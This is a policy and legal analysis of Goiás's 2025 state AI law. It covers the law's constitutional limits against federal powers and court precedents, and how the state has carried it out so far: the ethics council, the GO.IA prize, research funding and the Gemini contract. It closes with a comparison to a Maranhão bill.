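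If credit scoring stays out, she gains less. The bank would have to tell her that she is dealing with an AI system, and it could not unlawfully discriminate against her, directly or indirectly. CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, welcomed the inclusion of indirect discrimination because AI systems can have unintended effects. The ban on indirect discrimination would help an applicant whose bank gives lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods and so disadvantages an ethnic group. She would still depend on the LGPD, the data protection law, for an explanation of how the bank reached its decision.

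Another federal bill might help her in either case. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on consumers and AI that includes audits for discrimination and human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)).

### What the Constitution leaves to the states

AI does not appear in the Constitution's lists of powers, so the answer depends on what each rule about AI does. Article 22 lists the subjects of exclusive federal competence, on which only the Union may legislate unless Congress authorises the states to deal with specific points. They include:

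- "civil, commercial, criminal, procedural" and labour law (item I)
- "water, energy, informatics, telecommunications and broadcasting" (item IV)
- credit policy and insurance (item VII)
- foreign and interstate trade (item VIII)
- traffic and transport (item XI)
- "protection and processing of personal data" (item XXX, added in 2022)

Article 24 lists the areas of concurrent competence, in which the Union sets general rules and the states add their own. They include economic law, "production and consumption", the environment, and "science, technology, research, development and innovation". The courts treat consumer protection as part of consumption.

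If there are no federal general rules on one of these subjects, a state may legislate fully to meet its own needs. If Congress later passes general rules, paragraph 4 of article 24 "suspends the effectiveness" of the state law wherever the two conflict. The conflicting parts of the state law stay on the books without effect, and would apply again if Congress repealed the federal rules.

The federal bill's drafters had this system in mind. Article 1 of the 2024 draft that the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) reviewed in its *Parecer* describes the bill's contents as "general rules of national character". If Congress keeps that wording, states will find it harder to argue that their conflicting rules remain in force. Despite that wording, a court can still find that a particular federal rule is too detailed to be general.

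### The attorney general's defence

In *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205*, Oliveira argued that Goiás had stayed within its powers. He wrote that the law leaves the Union to regulate liability for damage and deals with subjects on which a state may make specific rules: economic and administrative law, education, science and innovation, the environment and consumption. He accepted that creating a general, binding regime for AI in Brazil is a task for the Union.

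Oliveira argued that Goiás's law would survive a national AI law because it neither legislates on civil law nor contradicts general rules on the subjects it covers. He also argued that federal general rules should set a minimum of principles, guidelines and aims, and leave the detail to the states. He added that the Supreme Federal Court presumes state laws valid when no federal law conflicts with them or fully covers the subject.

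This defence is convincing for most of the law. A state may decide how its own agencies use AI, what its schools teach and which research it funds. The chapters on these subjects make up the bulk of the 79 articles, and a national law for AI companies would not affect most of them.

The defence is much weaker for the articles that bind private parties. The note covers only one of the subjects in article 22, civil law, and omits informatics and data protection, the two closest to AI.

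Article 8, on automated decisions, is hard to separate from data protection, since a system that decides whether to give someone a loan must process that person's data. The LGPD, a federal law, already gives people a right to have such decisions reviewed and overlaps with much of the article, so the presumption Oliveira relied on is doubtful here. Goiás could answer that the article protects consumers. That argument fits a bank's customer but is weaker for a job applicant, whose case is closer to labour law.

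Articles 44 and 48 raise the same problem over informatics, because the duties they impose, such as audits and automatic security updates, regulate how software must work. Article 48 also applies to developers, so a company in São Paulo might have to redesign a product to sell it in Goiás, which raises the question of interstate trade. For self-driving vehicles, the duties also raise questions of traffic and transport.

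In its sandboxes, Goiás can relax its own rules but not federal ones, and the rules that matter most to an AI company, on data, credit, medical devices and telecommunications, are mainly federal. The ANPD already runs its own sandbox. TozziniFreire reports that the agency selected three companies, including one that works on the security of autonomous agents, for trials due to last until December 2026.

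The federal government was more active than Oliveira suggested, although there was still no general law on AI. The federal telecommunications agency, Anatel, published binding AI principles for operators on 30 April 2025, less than three weeks before Caiado signed the Goiás law. In February 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine adopted rules that leave the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor, a safeguard that the Goiás law's health chapter lacks. The rules took effect in August.

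Oliveira's promise that the state law will survive a national law is the weakest part of the note. Nobody can know whether a state law conflicts with federal rules that don't exist yet. The promise also depends on Congress limiting itself to principles, but the note describes the federal bill as highly detailed. If the bill passes in roughly its present form, the exceptions in article 8 would probably lose effect wherever they deny people a right the federal law grants. A state rule that only adds protection, such as a duty to update devices, would have a better chance, provided it was valid in the first place.

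### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The Supreme Federal Court has ruled on several state laws about technology and credit, with mixed results for the states.

The most helpful precedent for Goiás is from 2015, when the court upheld a Rio Grande do Sul law that gave preference to free software in state purchases. A political party had challenged the law. Goiás's preference for open-source AI is very similar, so it would probably survive a legal challenge too.

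In 2016 the court struck down laws from several states that made mobile phone operators install signal blockers in prisons. The laws were meant to stop prisoners using phones to organise crime, but the court held that they regulated telecommunications, a subject that belongs to the Union. This is a bad sign for articles 44 and 48, even if they serve a useful purpose, because article 22 lists informatics in the same item as telecommunications.

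In 2020 the court struck down a Rio Grande do Norte law that suspended repayments on payroll loans during the pandemic, because it interfered with civil law and credit policy. But in 2021 it upheld, as consumer protection, a Paraná law that stopped banks from offering loans to pensioners by telephone. The Paraná law governed how banks approached customers, while the Rio Grande do Norte law changed what borrowers owed under existing contracts.

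By that measure, the duty to tell a loan applicant about an automated decision has a fair chance of surviving as a consumer rule, because it changes what the bank must disclose and not the terms of the loan. The court could still find that the duty concerns personal data, which became an exclusive federal competence only after all four rulings. Those rulings are therefore a weaker guide to article 8 than to the rest of the law.

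### How a challenge would work

The most direct way to challenge the law is a direct action of unconstitutionality (ADI, its Portuguese initials) in the Supreme Federal Court. Only certain people and bodies may bring one, including the president, the prosecutor general, parties with seats in Congress, the national bar association and national business confederations. An ADI can target individual articles, so the court could strike down article 48 and leave the school programme in force.

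The question could also come up in an ordinary lawsuit, since any Brazilian judge may refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the Constitution. If the loan applicant sued her bank for failing to tell her about the automated decision, the bank could reply that Goiás had no power to require the disclosure. It would therefore help her to base her claim on the LGPD as well.

This uncertainty is also a problem for companies. In August 2025, three months after Goiás acted, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of neighbouring Minas Gerais, wrote that Brazil's lack of specific AI rules was creating legal uncertainty. A state law can do little to reduce that uncertainty for a company that sells across the country. It may add to it, because the company must decide whether to spend money on audits under articles that a court might later strike down.

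## What Goiás has done under the law

Goiás could carry out most of its AI law without waiting for Congress or the courts, because most of the articles concern the state's own agencies, schools and spending. By early December 2026 it had appointed the advisory council, held a prize competition and promised more money for AI research. It had also started giving state employees a closed Google product, despite the law's preference for open-source AI.

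It is harder to tell how much of this happened because of the law. *Inovação tecnológica em Goiás* points out that the state already had an innovation law from 2022 and a pact with universities and companies from 2023. Goiás could therefore have funded startups and laboratories without a new AI law, and only some of its later steps are clearly connected to that law.

| Date | Step | Connection to the Goiás law |
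|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Selection for the council's civil society seat | Explicit: the selection papers cite article 29 |
| 15 October 2025 | Decree naming the council's members | Clear: the law created the council |
| November 2025 | Planned summit on AI ethics | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Results of the GO.IA prize | Strong: name and organisers match article 21 |
| June 2026 | Gemini for state employees | None mentioned in the press report |
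| June 2026 | R$78 million for CEIA-UFG | None mentioned; state funding began in 2019 |
| December 2026 | Programme for ten AI startups | Unclear |

### The council

The law gave NEI-IA, the ethics and innovation council, until 17 August 2025 to adopt its internal rules. The state published its call for a civil society member only on 23 July, 65 days after the law. *Errata ao Edital de Seleção nº 1/2025* (Governo de Goiás, 2025) then set the final result for 2 September, so on that timetable the council could not have had all its members before the August deadline.

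The preliminary result, Governo de Goiás' *Edital nº 01/2025/SGG* (2025), ranks three organisations: ABEP-TIC, a national association of the public bodies that run IT for state governments, with 6 points; the Instituto Euvaldo Lodi, the industry body, with 4.25; and Sindinformática, an association of IT employers, with 2.75. The law reserves this seat for a civil society organisation working on digital rights or sustainable development, and none of the three obviously fits that description.

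Four people signed the result for the selection committee. Two of them, Alaor José da Silva Júnior and Natalia Cristina Lino, later joined the council as alternates for state departments. This is not necessarily improper, but it means that officials helped choose the outside member they would serve with.

Goiás named ten full members and ten alternates to the council in the October decree, two more of each than the minimum. Adriano da Rocha Lima, of the state government office (SGG), chairs it. The governor appointed three independent AI experts, although the law requires only one. As a result, the council is split five to five between public-sector and other members, even if CEIA-UFG counts as public. But the decree does not name the organisation behind the civil society seat. If ABEP-TIC kept its first place, six of the ten members have ties to public bodies.

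Article 29 also requires the council to take account of gender. Judging by their names, only one of the ten full members, Telma Soares of CEIA-UFG, and four of the ten alternates are women.

Searches for the council's internal rules, minutes, ethical guidelines and reports found only the decree and the selection papers. The council may have met and adopted rules without putting them online, but publishing is a large part of its job. Under the law, it is supposed to report on subjects as specific as the effects of using biomethane in data centres. The civil society member's term, from 2025 to 2027, was already more than half over by the time of the searches.

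Its rules also matter to companies that want to enter the permanent sandbox, but the sandbox for autonomous agents needs its own regulation. It is unclear whether either sandbox has admitted a project. Neither the prize results nor the press reports on CEIA-UFG's new funding mention one.

The SGG was meanwhile preparing ETOS.IA, which it described as the first international summit on ethics and AI. A notice in the state gazette (Governo de Goiás, 2025) lists the dates as 20–22 November 2025, the venue as a shopping centre in Goiânia, and the state's partner as the Instituto Campus Party. The notice only appoints officials to prepare and supervise the partnership agreement, so it is not evidence that the summit took place.

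### The GO.IA prize

The annual "Goiás Aberto" prize for AI is the clearest example of the state carrying out a programme that the law created. Article 21 requires the state research foundation to run the prize with the SGG and the science department. The same three bodies ran the 2025 call under that name, although the notice of results does not cite the law.

The notice, from the research foundation FAPEG, lists 55 entries. The judges selected three, put 35 on a reserve list and disqualified 17, including one with the title "To be decided". The winners were:

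- GAIA Edu, a set of open tutoring tools for personalised teaching
- Codex.AI, which helps to assign standard codes to diagnoses in the public health system
- an open platform for checking information and countering fraud, scams and other crimes online

Health had the most entries, with 15, followed by sustainable farming with 12. The farming entries included a camera system for weighing and counting cattle and a program for sorting tomatoes. None of the farming entries won, even though the law has a separate programme for AI in farming.

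The notice gives no prize amounts. The three winning systems are proposals, so it is too early to know whether they will work or whether the state will use them. GAIA Edu, for example, would help pupils learn with AI. Its win does not show that schools have begun to teach pupils about AI, which is the aim of the school programme *IA nas Escolas*.

### Money for research and startups

The largest sum went to CEIA-UFG, which was already well established. *Com foco na IA, governo de Goiás anuncia investimento* (Paulo, 2026) reports that Governor Daniel Vilela announced R$78 million for the institution on 25 June 2026, covering 2026 to 2031. Of this, R$40 million is for an AI data centre and an autonomous vehicle laboratory. The plan also supports more than 130 grant-holders at a time, visits abroad, startups and the return of Brazilian researchers from other countries.

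Vilela presented the agreement as an expansion of investments that Ronaldo Caiado had begun in 2019, six years before the law. The governor put the state's earlier contracts with the centre at almost R$50 million in all, which works out to about R$7 million a year. The new agreement averages R$13 million a year, but most of the money falls after the current governor's term ends in January 2027 and will depend on later budgets.

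The new data centre may be the State Centre for Open Computing and AI that the law provides for. The two have a similar purpose, but the law puts the SGG in charge of the state centre, while the science department signed the new agreement. Paulo mentions researchers, public bodies and partner companies as users, whereas the law also offers computing power to students, startups and small firms. A startup with no link to CEIA-UFG might therefore gain little.

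Paulo (2026) reported in *Com suporte do Ceia, UEG e universidades privadas de Goiás* that CEIA-UFG is to mentor researchers at the state university and at private universities so that they can set up their own AI centres. It is also to share its data centre with them.

Work has also begun at the federal university on a modular data centre called the "AI factory". It will house CEIA-UFG's 12 supercomputers and another that the university's advanced computing laboratory is acquiring, according to O Popular's *Maior uso de IA leva a reforço de data centers em Goiás*. It is unclear whether this is part of the R$40 million project. The newspaper also mentioned private expansion plans and attributed the building work to a sharp rise in demand for AI. Demand would bring some data centres to Goiás even without the law, so new construction alone does not show that the state's tax breaks or faster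 licensing worked, or even that any company received them.

The most recent programme is much smaller. In December 2026 the state offered R$200,000 to each of ten AI startups, with applications open until February 2027 (Jornal de Brasília's *Goiás lança programa de R$ 2 milhões para startups de IA* (2026)). Article 18 of the law allows this kind of support, but the 2022 innovation law might allow it too. The programme can reach only a small fraction of the more than 600 startups that Caiado had boasted of in the state.

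### Gemini and the open-source preference

The best test of the law so far is the state's decision to use Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Under the law, the state should prefer AI models that it can inspect, change and run on its own computers. Gemini is a closed product, so the state can do none of these things with the underlying model.

Ariadne (2026), in *Goiás será o primeiro estado do Brasil a oferecer inteligência artificial Gemini*, reported on 8 June 2026, the day before the official launch, that the state would begin with 500 Gemini licences and expand in stages to 20,000. Employees would use Gemini to search the state gazette, summarise information, draft official opinions and manage email. It would also help with public purchasing and with cases at Procon Goiás, the consumer protection agency.

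None of this is illegal in itself, because the law allows exceptions. The responsible agency needed a technical reason for choosing a closed product (article 4) and had to send its justification to NEI-IA beforehand for a non-binding analysis (article 57). If the state has adopted the purchasing rule in article 15, the agency also needed a study showing that open models were unavailable or inadequate.

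Such a justification is possible but not easy. Open models can summarise documents and draft routine texts, so it would be hard to argue that no open alternative exists. The agency would have a better case if it cited security, technical support, or how well Gemini works with software that employees already use. It might also say that the state lacks the computers and specialists to run an open model for 20,000 people.

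Fourth place in the state's own prize, at the top of the reserve list, went to Aurora, a proposed open AI platform to help public bodies write administrative opinions. The state has made this one of Gemini's main uses. Aurora may have been only a plan, and a prize entry can't replace a product that works on thousands of computers. Still, the state had evidence three months before the launch that someone was trying to build an open alternative.

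Ariadne describes how the state would protect its data but does not mention the Goiás law, a technical justification or a review by NEI-IA. Searches for the council's reports also found no review of Gemini. This does not show that the state broke the law, because a justification could be in the contract file and neither article 4 nor article 57 explicitly requires the state to publish it. But the public cannot tell whether the state followed its own preference, which it adopted partly to make AI easier to audit.

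The contract also weakens the argument that the open-source preference works against companies such as Google, which Costa named among those with an interest in Goiás's bills. Despite the preference, the contract brings Google's products into the daily work of up to 20,000 state employees.

Google may also have a role in training those employees. According to undated Goiás government minutes on a programme called "Capacita IA", managers were to take a Google course on generative AI in August, and other staff were to take Google courses from September. Courses on ethics and safety were to follow in October. The state was also seeking partnerships with Meta and Amazon's cloud business. The law requires continuous training for public servants, but it also favours open tools in education, and these plans rely heavily on companies that sell or promote their own tools.

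The rights in article 12 matter more to the public than the brand of software. Suppose the shop assistant whose bank refused her a loan complains to Procon Goiás, and an official uses Gemini to analyse her case. If Procon rejects the complaint, it must give her the factual reasons, and a human must decide any appeal. The official could meet the duty to give reasons by checking Gemini's summary against the documents she sent. If the official copied a mistaken summary into the decision, the shop assistant would have to notice the error and appeal.

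### An academic assessment

*Inovação tecnológica em Goiás*, a conference paper in proceedings published by the events platform Even3, is a documentary study. Its authors read the full text of the law twice, first for an overview and then to analyse its formal qualities, its fit with the current market, and its chances of working in practice. They did not interview officials or examine spending.

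They judged the law favourably on the first two points. On the third, they concluded that the law still lacked concrete means for carrying out and evaluating the policy. They wanted economic incentives, digital infrastructure, technical training and independent oversight. They also cited a 2025 ranking that put Goiás eighth among Brazilian states for competitiveness but 26th for innovation.

The criticism of oversight holds up well. The SGG chairs the council meant to monitor the state's use of AI, and there is little public record of the council's work. The criticism of funding is now partly out of date, since the study appears to predate the prize results and the R$78 million agreement, but that money is a fixed amount with an end date.

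The study is less reliable on legal questions. It treats the assembly's passage of the law and the attorney general's note defending it as signs that the law is valid, but neither settles whether the state had the power to regulate private AI. It also finds no clear guidelines on professional training, although article 55 contains seven.

### The Maranhão bill

The law has also influenced a bill in another state. Carlos Lula's bill in Maranhão is dated 20 May 2025, the day after Caiado signed the Goiás law. In a justification attached to the bill, published by the Assembleia Legislativa do Maranhão, Lula acknowledged the Goiás law as a relevant reference but said the bill adapted that model rather than reproducing it.

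Both halves of that statement are partly true. Much of the bill's wording is plainly copied. It has the same open-source preference with the same exception, the same three exceptions for automated decisions, and a school programme with the same name. It also repeats the preference for biomethane and the ban on commissions drawn from a single profession, two provisions too unusual to match by coincidence.

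But Lula also changed some of the most disputed parts:

| Subject | Goiás law | Maranhão bill |
|---|---|---|
| Presuming that new technology is risky | Forbidden | No such rule |
| Rights over automated decisions | Public and private sectors | Public sector only |
| Forbidden grounds of discrimination | Ethnicity, religion, sexual and gender orientation | Also race, colour, origin, disability and socioeconomic status, among others |
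| Systems contrary to fundamental rights | Banned if that is their purpose | Banned if they conflict with those rights |
| Agents and AI in devices | Detailed duties | Mentioned only as an area for research |
| Evaluation | Public consultation after four years | Also a review every three years, with public indicators |

Several of these changes improve on the original. The Maranhão ban could cover a system that unintentionally violated people's rights, while the Goiás ban probably would not. The bill also explicitly forbids indirect discrimination. But its rights over automated decisions cover only the public sector, so they would not help someone whose bank refused a loan.

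The narrower bill is also easier to defend in court because it drops most of the duties on private companies that might intrude on federal powers. It creates no equivalent of NEI-IA. Lula explained that a deputy's bill could not create administrative bodies or compulsory spending, a limit that did not apply to the Goiás governor. It is unclear what became of the bill after Lula drafted it.
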